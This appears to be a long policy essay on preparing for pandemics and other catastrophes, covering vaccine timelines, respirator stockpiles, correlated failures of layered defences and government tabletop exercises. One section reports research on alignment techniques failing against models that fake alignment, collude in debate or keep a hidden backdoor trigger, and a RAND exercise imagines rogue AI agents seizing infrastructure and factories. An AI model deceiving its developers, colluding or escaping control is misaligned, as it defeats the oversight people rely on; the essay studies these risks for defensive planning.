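In 2021, Britain launched the 100 Days Mission to shorten that delay. Its goal is to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a virus with pandemic potential. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites modelling in which meeting this goal would have prevented more than 8.3 million COVID-19 deaths and $1.4 trillion in productivity losses from illness. The foreword puts the saving to the world economy at $13 trillion. CEPI, the coalition that funds much of the vaccine work, helped to produce the report and has an interest in large figures, but even a small fraction of $1.4 trillion would pay for a great deal of preparation.

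In May 2026, health authorities declared an international emergency over an outbreak in the Congo of Bundibugyo virus, one of four viruses known to cause Ebola disease in people. Doctors already had an effective vaccine, Ervebo, against another of the four, formerly called Zaire ebolavirus. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) explains that researchers had concentrated on that virus because it had caused most earlier outbreaks, while Bundibugyo had caused only two. Planning for the more likely virus was reasonable, but it left people without a licensed vaccine when Bundibugyo spread.

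Preparation made the response faster. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that CEPI funded three vaccines within two weeks, each using a different technology. The Serum Institute of India needed 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient for the first trials of Oxford University's candidate. Volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case. In the West African epidemic of 2014–16, reaching that stage took more than twice as long, even though scientists had already begun work on a vaccine.

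But none of the new vaccines had been approved by day 100. By then, the Congo had recorded more than 5,515 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths, according to Cullinan's *Ebola At 100 Days* (2026). A trial of whether the Oxford vaccine prevents the disease began on 30 November, about 28 weeks after the emergency began. By that date, there had been over 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to Epicentre's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

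On these figures, even a perfect vaccine given to everyone on day 100 could have prevented at most about 54% of the cases, because the rest came earlier. A real vaccine would have prevented fewer, because the mission's target is to start large-scale production by day 100, not to finish vaccinating people. Lurie and Kelland say that surveillance and contact tracing in the Congo were too weak to support an effective rollout in any case.

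Basic public health work can end an outbreak without a tailored product. Uganda confirmed cases of Bundibugyo Ebola in May and had ended its outbreak by early September, according to Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026). Like Congo, it had no approved vaccine for the virus, but health authorities moved fast to control the spread. The Congolese response faced a dangerous security situation, so the same methods might not have been enough there.

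Ervebo, the only Ebola vaccine available at scale, might also help against Bundibugyo. Researchers have been testing this since October and don't yet know how well it works. Médecins Sans Frontières wants more people to have access to the vaccine and points to encouraging observations in the field. Epicentre's *Waiting Is Not an Option* (2026) sets out its case. Smallpox vaccine protects against mpox, which is caused by a related virus, but other vaccines may not protect against relatives of the viruses they target.

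A finished Bundibugyo vaccine would have been better than a fast start on one. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, describes the obstacle as a market failure in *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* (2026). Gavi and CEPI have set out to fix it with a joint funding plan. Public money could take candidate vaccines for the most worrying viruses through early safety trials before an outbreak, so that only their efficacy would be left to test. Doing this for every virus would be too expensive, so someone still has to choose which virus families, and which viruses within them, to fund.

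### Two American decisions in 2025

In May 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced Generation Gold Standard, a $500 million programme to develop universal flu and coronavirus vaccines from whole killed viruses. In August, it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money should go to broader vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate.

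The two programmes aim for different kinds of breadth. A successful universal vaccine would protect people against a new strain before anyone had identified it, but would do nothing against a virus from another family. Developers could aim an mRNA platform at either virus, but only after the outbreak had started.

An invented example shows how much the universal vaccine has to get right. Suppose a pandemic would do 100 units of harm, 40 of them before a platform vaccine is ready. The platform vaccine then prevents 90% of the remaining 60, which leaves a loss of 46. A universal vaccine that people already have prevents 60% of the whole 100, which leaves 40, but only if it works and the new virus belongs to a family it covers. If f is the chance that both are true:

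Expected loss with the universal vaccine: 100 − 60f

Loss with the platform: 46

The universal vaccine is the better single purchase only if f is above 90%. If the early harm were 70 units instead of 40, the platform would leave a loss of 73 and the threshold would fall to 45%. The case for universal vaccines is therefore strongest for very fast pandemics. The two work well together, since the universal vaccine reduces harm while people wait for the platform to deliver.

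Supporters of mRNA strongly opposed the cuts. *Defending Against the Next Bioweapon* (Coller, 2026) calls mRNA the only countermeasure that can keep up with biological weapons designed using AI. That claim is too strong, because the first Bundibugyo vaccine to reach efficacy testing in the Congo was Oxford's, which uses a modified chimpanzee virus instead of mRNA. Moderna's mRNA vaccine was close behind, with doses already in the country.

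Work on the platform continued after the American decisions, but other funders had to pay more of the cost. CEPI is paying to develop both Bundibugyo vaccines. In December 2025, it agreed to provide up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of Moderna's pandemic flu vaccine, after the US government had cancelled awards worth more than $700 million. CEPI has much less money than the US government, and in August 2026 it still needed $128 million to keep its Bundibugyo programme on schedule. The universal vaccine programme planned to begin human trials of a flu vaccine in 2026 and aimed for approval in 2029, so it offers no protection yet.

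### Protection before a vaccine arrives

Even a vaccine that met the 100-day target could come too late. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, imagine a deadly airborne disease that keeps spreading under strict lockdown, with cases doubling every 3.43 days. They estimate that the United States has about 16 million vital workers, the people who keep services such as power, water and hospitals running. Starting from one infection, the time until half of them have caught the disease is:

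3.43 × log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 79 days

In the same scenario, an effective vaccine reaches the whole population 130 days after the authorities detect the disease. Patel and colleagues therefore recommend stockpiling reusable rubber respirators that filter both inhaled and exhaled air, and equipment to clean the air in vital workplaces.

They also calculate how much protection these workers need. Three factors multiply together: how much the respirator cuts what a healthy wearer breathes in, how much it cuts what an infected wearer breathes out, and how many times an hour the room gets the equivalent of a complete change of air. With their assumptions for a severe disease and a high-risk workplace, the product has to be at least 100,000. If everyone wears the same respirator, and it works equally well in both directions, the air cleaning required is:

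| Reduction in each direction | Air changes needed per hour |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 1,000 |
| 100 times | 10 |
| 200 times | 2.5 |

Patel and colleagues recommend 2.5 air changes an hour. In simulated work, these respirators reduce exposure by a factor of between 100 and 1,000 on average, so the plan is feasible in theory. But American regulators assume a factor of only 10, which nearly all wearers should reach. With that little protection, no ordinary building could change its air fast enough to make up the difference. The stockpile's value depends heavily on whether people have respirators that fit and keep them on.

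The estimate also assumes that the government responds immediately and that everyone complies, which is very optimistic. Physical protection is harder against a pathogen that could multiply and persist in the environment. For that case, Patel and colleagues propose sealed suits and shelters with filtered air, and recommend building and testing prototypes first.

Respirators are probably cheap for the breadth of protection they offer. At an assumed price of $40 each, one for every vital worker would cost $640 million, which is less than three years of anthrax vaccine at the $250 million a year used above. That figure excludes fitting, storage and air cleaners. The evidence for air cleaning is also less complete than the evidence for a licensed vaccine, and Fist and colleagues want the government to pay for large trials of ultraviolet lamps and germ-killing vapours. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues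 also find that no institution is clearly responsible for preparing protective equipment.

### What AI changes

Fist and colleagues argue that AI will help biological attackers more than defenders, because attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can increasingly supply, while defenders mostly lack factories, equipment and other physical things that take time to build. According to the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, also concludes that biology favours the attacker.

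In the Bundibugyo response, developers had vaccine candidates within weeks but then needed months for trials, money and approvals. An AI system that designed a vaccine in an afternoon would therefore have brought the efficacy trial forward only slightly. This favours defences that are in place before an outbreak, such as respirators and spare factory capacity.

Attackers still face physical obstacles, so governments can try to add to them. In *Deterrence by Resilience* (Harvard's Belfer Center, August 2026), Sherwood Randall recommends that companies selling synthetic DNA check both their customers and what the ordered sequences do. Checking function is broader than comparing orders with a list of known pathogens, because a new design may match nothing on the list. But checking function would probably flag more legitimate researchers' orders by mistake.

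AI can help defenders as well. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) added AI to the commission's technology priorities, partly for disease surveillance and developing countermeasures. Both uses would save time, but surveillance may be the better investment, because detecting an outbreak two weeks earlier leaves two more weeks for every later measure.

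Participants in a RAND exercise came to a similar view, ranking better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about policy, depending on whether they thought AI made existing biological threats somewhat worse or changed them completely, but early warning is useful in either case. The ranking is expert opinion rather than evidence that such a system would work.

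Sherwood Randall recommends funding both broad and tailored measures: protective equipment, tests, treatments, adaptable platforms, and prototype vaccines for the most dangerous virus families. These are meant to make biological weapons less attractive to attackers by making them unlikely to achieve much. That could deter a government, but it won't prevent a natural outbreak or an accident, where the measures are worth funding only if they limit the damage.

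To deal with the shortage of factories, the Belfer report proposes a reserve modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which American airlines agree to lend aircraft to the military in an emergency. Biotechnology companies would make their laboratories, computing power and production lines available in a crisis. A commentary in Fortune (2023) proposes contract clauses that let companies switch to emergency work. Factories that make ordinary vaccines every year would also keep the staff and suppliers that standby programmes tend to lose.

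## Whether a mix of defences fails together

The Belfer Center's mix of respirators, treatments, vaccines and spare factories is a portfolio. A planner who spreads money across several threats and kinds of defence can be wrong about one of them and still have some protection. Spreading the money helps less if the defences are likely to fail together or the threats are likely to occur together.

### What spreading the money achieves

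Suppose that half a budget buys half the protection in the invented loss table. A government that splits its money between the defences tailored to A and B then loses 50 under either threat, instead of 10 if it guesses the threat correctly or 90 if it guesses wrong. If A and B are equally likely, the average loss is 50 with or without the split, but the split removes the risk of losing 90 to either of them. It doesn't help against the unforeseen threat C, where the loss is still 90.

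The broad defence has losses of 40, 40 and 50, which are lower than this mixture's in every column. But the losses in the table are correct only if every defence works as designed. If the broad defence might fail outright, the government may want another layer behind it.

Suppose two layers guard against the same threat, each fails 10% of the time, and an attack succeeds only if both fail. If the failures are independent, this happens 1% of the time (10% of 10%). In general:

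chance that both fail = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each layer's chance of failing, and r is the correlation between failures, which is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

| Correlation | Chance that both layers fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

A planner who assumes independence when the correlation is 0.3 underestimates the risk nearly fourfold. The second layer still cuts the failure rate from 10% to 3.7%.

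Assuming that defences fail independently becomes a bigger mistake as the number of layers grows. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Real defences are somewhere in between. If a stolen administrator's password would defeat every layer, and the chance of theft is 3%, the overall failure rate can't fall below 3% however many layers the planner adds, so protecting the password better would reduce the risk far more than adding an eleventh layer.

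Correlation also affects which layers to buy. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, multiplies the chance of joint failure by a "dependence factor" for every layer after the first. Suppose the same money buys either two layers that each fail 10% of the time or four that each fail 20%. If the layers are independent, the four weaker layers are better, with a joint failure rate of 0.16% instead of 1%. With a dependence factor of 3, the joint failure rate is 4.3% for the four weaker layers and 3% for the two stronger ones, so the two stronger layers are better.

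### Threats that arrive together

Spreading money across defences works best when the threats they address occur at different times, but AI could make those threats occur together. A model that gets better at planning, solving technical problems and writing persuasively could help hackers, makers of biological weapons and propagandists all at once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cyber, biological and persuasion threats each have a 10% chance of causing a crisis this year. If they are independent, the chance of at least two crises is 2.8%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a leap in AI capability. With a leap, each threat has a 55% chance of causing a crisis, and without one, 5%. Each threat's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance of at least two crises rises to 6.4%, and the chance of all three rises from 0.1% to 1.7%.

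The possibility of simultaneous crises weakens the case for shared reserves. One emergency team that can handle any crisis is cheaper than three specialised teams, but it can't respond to three crises in different places at once. Memory-safe code and air filters avoid this problem because they can protect many places at the same time.

Attackers can also resemble each other, and Lohn finds that this helps a defender because whatever stops one will probably stop the rest. If 100 independent attackers each have a 1% chance of breaking into a company, at least one succeeds 63% of the time. If they all use the same AI tool in the same way, they all succeed or all fail, so the chance of a breach falls to 1%. But if each attacker targets a different hospital, their similarity creates a 1% chance that they breach all 100 hospitals at once.

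### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote. This method, N-version programming, relies on the teams making different mistakes. Airbus used two versions to control the wing flaps and slats of its A310. If the two programs disagreed, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the crew to land safely.

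*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

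The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures per program in a million tests. But on 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed, which is about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all appeared at both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. More than one student missed one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

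Diversity was still worth having, because a majority vote among three programs would have cut failures about 19-fold. The failure counts imply that at least two of three programs picked at random would have failed together in about 37 of the million tests, on average, compared with about 700 failures for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed in only about one test, so an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a cut of more than 600-fold.

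Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other programs. The programs they tested were short, with no more than about 1,000 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. However, the student with the most experience with such systems also made several of the shared mistakes.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't settle whether defences fail together in systems that must almost never fail. Checking a joint failure rate of one in ten billion would take tens of billions of trials. Planners who combine defences against an AI catastrophe are worse off, because they can't run even one full trial.

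### Language models that make the same mistakes

Several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as one. Language models have made programs cheap enough that people are experimenting with many versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The extra versions add less protection if the models that write them tend to make the same mistakes.

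*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines shared errors in more than 350 models. In a set of 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

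Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

Some overlap in mistakes is natural, because a multiple-choice question may include a wrong answer that would tempt anyone. But the overlap makes it harder for one model to catch another's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked shared mistakes as correct. Suppose two models are both wrong on the same 5% of questions, and people notice a mistake only when the models disagree. If the models give the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, mistakes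 go unnoticed on 3% of all questions, compared with 1.7% if the models chose their wrong answers at random.

Today's models make fewer mistakes than those in the study, but if the trend has continued, their remaining mistakes are more alike, so a second model may catch a smaller share of them.

A November 2026 study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen distinguishes the risk that AI systems make similar mistakes from the risk of depending on a common supplier. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) calls the first correlation risk and the second concentration risk. A bank that buys AI products from three companies may still face concentration risk if all three rent the same cloud service. Even if they don't, the products may make similar bad decisions because they learned from similar data. The study relied on 50 interviews, 36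 of them with Zurich's own executives, and did not measure how often such failures happen.

### Whether alignment techniques share weaknesses

AI companies increasingly plan to combine several imperfect techniques for making models safe. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They judged that three of the cheapest fail under the same five conditions. The three are training a model on human ratings, on ratings from another AI, and on supervision from a weaker system. All three are vulnerable if, for example, a model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

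Two other techniques complement each other better. In AI debate, two models argue before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Collusion doesn't affect this technique, but a model that becomes deceptive early might fool it. Dung and Mai judge that the two techniques share only one of the seven weaknesses: a model may behave well in training but dangerously in new situations. Six of the seven techniques share that weakness.

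These are two researchers' judgements, not test results. Nobody has shown that debate works in the most advanced models or that it can be combined with representation engineering. The worry about the cheaper techniques does have some experimental support. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which three standard kinds of safety training, used together, failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour from a model.

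Dung and Mai recommend giving priority to techniques that fail in different circumstances, even if they are less reliable individually. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the existing layer fails 10% of the time. If we add a second layer that also fails 10% of the time, and the two layers' failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail together 5.5% of the time. If we instead add an independent layer that fails half the time, both fail together 5% of the time.

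### One flaw in most of the web

In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, software that runs some 70% of websites, fixed two critical flaws that let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. The flaws were more than a decade old, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). Researchers had found several worrying PHP bugs in 2024, but these remained unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a security team used AI to help build working attacks.

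*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers had made their first attempts by 17 October, four days before the fixes came out, and that mass activity began soon afterwards. Many servers were running outdated versions. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) adds that some operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all and how to check for the fix.

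Websites with different owners, designs and hosting companies all depended on the same code. But this also made the repair easier, because one group of maintainers could write fixes for everyone. Whittaker concludes that the world largely averted a wave of mass hacking. If those websites had used ten different languages, a flaw in one would have exposed far fewer of them, but ten groups of maintainers would have had to look for flaws and fix them.

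Infrastructure may be developing a similar dependence on AI. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), notes that AI is becoming essential to running power grids, transport and communications. AI data centres in turn need power, water and telecommunications. A blackout caused by an AI failure could therefore shut down AI tools that engineers need to restore power.

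Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails. This would remove a layer of defence very different from the software it backs up. They compare the situation to that of utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They want protective measures now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

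### When a broad defence is a single point of failure

A government that relies on one broad defence loses its protection against every threat if that defence fails. Suppose threats A and B both arrive, and any defence that works stops its threats completely. The government could have one broad defence that fails 10% of the time, or two tailored defences that each fail 10% of the time, independently.

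| What happens | One broad defence | Two tailored defences |
|---|---|---|
| Neither threat gets through | 90% | 81% |
| One threat gets through | 0% | 18% |
| Both threats get through | 10% | 1% |

The broad defence fails less often than the tailored pair, but when it fails it lets both threats through. An average of 0.2 threats get through with either option. The tailored pair is therefore better if suffering both threats is more than twice as bad as suffering one. For example, a region can send patients elsewhere when one hospital closes, but not when they all do. The broad defence is better if even one successful attack would be intolerable.

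If the tailored defences' failures have a correlation of 0.3, both threats get through 3.7% of the time instead of 1%. The correlation could come from a shared cloud provider, AI model or team of engineers. In the extreme case, where a failure in something they share disables both, they are as exposed as the broad defence and probably harder to maintain. Tailored defences also fail together against a threat nobody foresaw, even if they share no components.

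A broad defence is less likely to fail everywhere at once if it consists of many separate copies rather than one shared system. If every hospital keeps its own offline backup, one faulty backup doesn't affect the others, but if they all use the same online backup company, they could all lose their data in one break-in. Attackers looking for the weakest point would therefore have good reason to target that company. Respirators also work independently once people have them, unless they share a manufacturing defect.

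A sensible portfolio would include broad defences that work in different ways. Memory-safe code and offline backups both protect a hospital against many cyberattacks, but a mistake in the code wouldn't normally damage a disconnected backup. Two AI security tools might be much less independent, even if they come from different companies.

### What diversification costs

Splitting purchases between two suppliers makes each order smaller and often raises prices. Staff must learn two systems, install two sets of updates and look for flaws in both. It takes about five people to keep one post staffed around the clock, so a team of ten can watch two different systems continuously but not four. Diversity can also add weak points. If an attacker needs to break into only one of two email systems to steal the same files, running both makes theft easier.

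Splitting a budget can also make each defence worse. Suppose one well-funded layer fails 5% of the time, while a layer with half the funding fails 10% of the time. If the failures of two half-funded layers are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. If the correlation between their failures is 0.5, both fail together 5.5% of the time, slightly more often than the single layer fails. The two layers are better than the single one only if the correlation is below about 0.44.

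A small organisation may therefore do better with one well-run system and an offline backup than with several systems that nobody has time to maintain. A government or large company can support more variety, but variety alone doesn't guarantee that defences will fail independently. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for failures that several parts have in common and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make designs fail differently. Planners could do the same for AI defences by listing the models, cloud services, suppliers and staff behind each one, then switching off one shared item in an exercise to see how many defences stop working.

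## How governments have used these methods, and with what results

Governments have used robust decision making and related methods for decades, most often to plan for water, floods and energy. Security cases are rarer. One of the clearest is terrorism insurance, where Congress had to decide how many kinds of attack to cover.

### Terrorism insurance

The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $35 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism. Webel (2007), in *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, explains that insurers had too little data on the probability and severity of attacks to set a price. In 2002, Congress passed a law committing the government to pay part of insurers' losses after a large attack. By 2007, when the law was due to expire, the government would pay 85% of each insurer's losses above a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $500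 million in losses would pay $245 million, and the government would pay $255 million. The programme covered up to $100 billion of losses a year across all insurers.

Few insurers covered nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attacks, even with this help. In September 2007, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required them to.

RAND researchers compared options for the government's terrorism insurance programme across a wide range of scenarios. *Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2007) gives interim results for three of them: keeping the programme, letting it expire, or keeping it and requiring insurers to offer extra cover. Keeping the programme was better than letting it expire for conventional attacks, but did little about unconventional ones. Adding the requirement also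 had little benefit for unconventional attacks and could have significant unintended consequences for conventional ones, so broadening the programme could have damaged protection that already worked.

The final report recommended that, alongside any such requirement, the government lower the deductible and give insurers firmer assurance that they would never owe anything above the $100 billion cap. Lempert called this "a robust strategy", according to Insurance Journal's *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2007).

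The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) also estimated that extending the federal terrorism insurance programme would cost $3.5 billion over five years and $8.4 billion over ten, which delayed the House vote by at least a week, according to the insurance website InsureReinsure. CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk* describes its estimating method as expected value. But Lloyd Dixon, an economist on the RAND team, said the programme ultimately saved taxpayers money, according to ProgramBusiness' *RAND Says TRIA Backstop Good for Insurance Marketplace Taxpayers*. He reasoned that the government covers losses from the largest attacks, and in return insurers pay more of the cost of smaller, more likely ones.

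Both could be right if the government would have helped uninsured victims anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that the government always pays half of uninsured losses, the programme raises the insured share from 20% to 60%, and after a huge attack the government also pays $40 billion of the insurers' bill.

| Government spending | $10 billion attack | $100 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | $4 billion | $40 billion |
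| With the programme | $2 billion | $60 billion |

The programme saves $2 billion after the smaller attack and costs an extra $20 billion after the larger one. It therefore saves money overall if smaller attacks are more than ten times as likely as larger ones. An estimate that counted only payments under the programme would show only a cost. An RDM analyst would report the factor of ten, and officials could debate whether the real ratio was above or below it.

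President Bush signed an extension in December 2007 that kept the programme in similar form until the end of 2014, according to VoxEU's *The political economy of terrorism risk financing markets*. The law strengthened the assurance about the cap, as RAND had advised, but left the deductible at 20%. It also dropped the requirement to cover unconventional attacks. Congress avoided the option RAND had warned against, but not necessarily because of the study. Many insurers also disliked the requirement, and the Senate committee's bill had been a simpler seven-year extension all along.

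Dixon, Dworsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Future of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, found that terrorism insurance had remained widely available under the Act and that its price had fallen, although about 40% of policyholders still didn't buy it. They could not say how much cover insurers would have offered without it. No attack had triggered a payment by then, so the programme's main purpose was still untested.

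### Rivers, coasts and Treasury guidance

Water planners have used these methods more than most. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019) consider traditional prediction-based planning inadequate because river flows and rainfall appear to be diverging from the historical record.

The Colorado River Basin Study of 2012 is a large example. The federal Bureau of Reclamation and seven states wanted to know whether the river could meet demand until 2060. With RAND's help, they simulated more than 20,000 futures with different river flows, levels of demand and rules for operating reservoirs. They then looked for what the failures had in common. The upper states risked missing their required deliveries downstream if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 13.8 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 11.2 million. (An acre-foot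 is about 1.2 million litres.)

The study compared packages of measures without choosing one, and working groups on subjects such as conservation and reuse followed. The river's average flow since 2000 has been well below 13.8 million acre-feet. The government declared the first official shortage in 2021, and the two main reservoirs fell to record lows the next year. The study had described the danger well in advance, but that wasn't enough to get seven states to agree on who should use less water.

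Louisiana used its analysis to choose specific projects. For its 2012 coastal master plan, the state assessed nearly 400 possible projects to restore land and reduce flooding, using a computer tool that RAND helped build. It tested them in a few scenarios for sea level, sinking land and storms, and selected 109 projects with a budget of $50 billion over 50 years. The legislature approved the plan unanimously. This is much stronger evidence of influence than the Colorado study provides.

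But in 2025, after construction had begun, the state cancelled one of the plan's most important projects, a channel costing about $3 billion that would have carried river sediment into disappearing marshland. The reasons included rising costs and opposition from fishing communities, which testing the plan against a range of sea levels couldn't reveal. Planners who test a defence only against physical threats could miss similar problems.

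Since 2009, the British Treasury has recommended real options analysis for some climate decisions, in a supplement to the Green Book, its guide to judging public spending. The method suits projects where the government will learn more later and can adjust. Suppose, with invented figures, that wider foundations add £10 million to the cost of a sea wall but would let engineers raise it later for £30 million instead of replacing it for £100 million, a saving of £70 million. Ignoring the timing of the payments, the wider foundations are worthwhile if the chance of needing a higher wall is above about 14% (10 ÷ 70). An ordinary appraisal based on one forecast of sea level might reject them. The guidance allows officials to pay for flexibility, but it doesn't show how often they do. The Thames Estuary plan is the best-known British example of planning in stages.

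### Rehearsing an AI crisis

RAND has been running exercises on advanced AI, called Day After AGI, with current and former officials. In each session, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the president's most senior national security advisers in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They recommend a response, learn that the situation has changed, and recommend another. RAND had earlier used the format for nuclear proliferation, and it ran one exercise on information warfare six times in 1995, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. Rich Girven of RAND reports that the AGI team ran 52 sessions using nine scenarios in about a year. He describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

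*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these sessions. In the scenario, a cyberattack hits American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators attribute the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories.

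The participants wanted very different responses depending on the culprit. If it was China, they saw an act of war that might require moving forces towards Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to shut down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly do both at once, and choosing the wrong tailored response could have been disastrous.

They therefore also looked for responses that made sense whoever was responsible, which they called no-regret options. They suggested hardening infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. Only the hardening might easily qualify under the stricter definition used for the Institute for Progress's recommendations. Isolating a data centre that turned out not to be compromised could interrupt services for millions of people.

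The sessions revealed several gaps:

- The government had little ability to shut down selected machines, and participants didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first.
- It would need AI companies' expertise to analyse the agents quickly, but had no established way to get it.
- It had no plan for tracking compromised systems, and no channel to China for discussing a rogue AI.
- Finance, food and health care needed backup systems.

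Participants in one session also pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephones and networks they planned to use.

These gaps partly reflect who took part and what they were told. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of whom attended the last session. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Smith and colleagues also chose to emphasise loss of control, which helps explain why participants wanted ways to switch machines off.

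In the Two Moonshots scenario, which involves no attack, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has already built AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of the exercise. Participants wanted the government to be able to check such technical claims and to have an agreed way of working with AI companies, but they disagreed about what to do next. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with China. A better forecast of China's progress would not have settled the disagreement, because it was partly about which danger mattered more.

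European governments have held similar exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals use a fictional government-backed model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. In the second half, a competitor releases an equally capable model that anyone can download. Officials could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but that would not stop attacks using the downloadable model. Protecting hospitals and power grids would help against attacks using either model.

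The officials spent much of their time debating whether they were in a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise co-hosted in spring 2025 by Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet.

The American and European participants faced different crises, but both groups wanted governments to have their own ability to assess AI models. Shenk and colleagues report that the capabilities proposed in the Viral Uplift exercise included early warning of disease, monitoring of proliferation and better intelligence. A capability that people ask for in several unrelated crises is a good candidate for early funding. However, people playing presidential advisers for two hours will nearly always want more information,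 so the format may partly explain the agreement.

### How an exercise differs from an RDM analysis

Because these exercises have different people respond to the same scenario, they are better than an RDM analysis for discovering what planners have forgotten. In an RDM analysis, researchers test the same plan against different scenarios, which is better for finding out when the plan fails and how badly.

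More sessions make it more likely that someone will notice a weakness. If each group has a 25% chance of spotting a particular weakness, and the groups think independently, four groups have a 68% chance of finding it between them and ten have a 94% chance. But repeating the scenario doesn't show how much the weakness matters in other futures. It also doesn't show whether fixing the weakness would be worth the money, because participants can ask for a new capability without paying for it.

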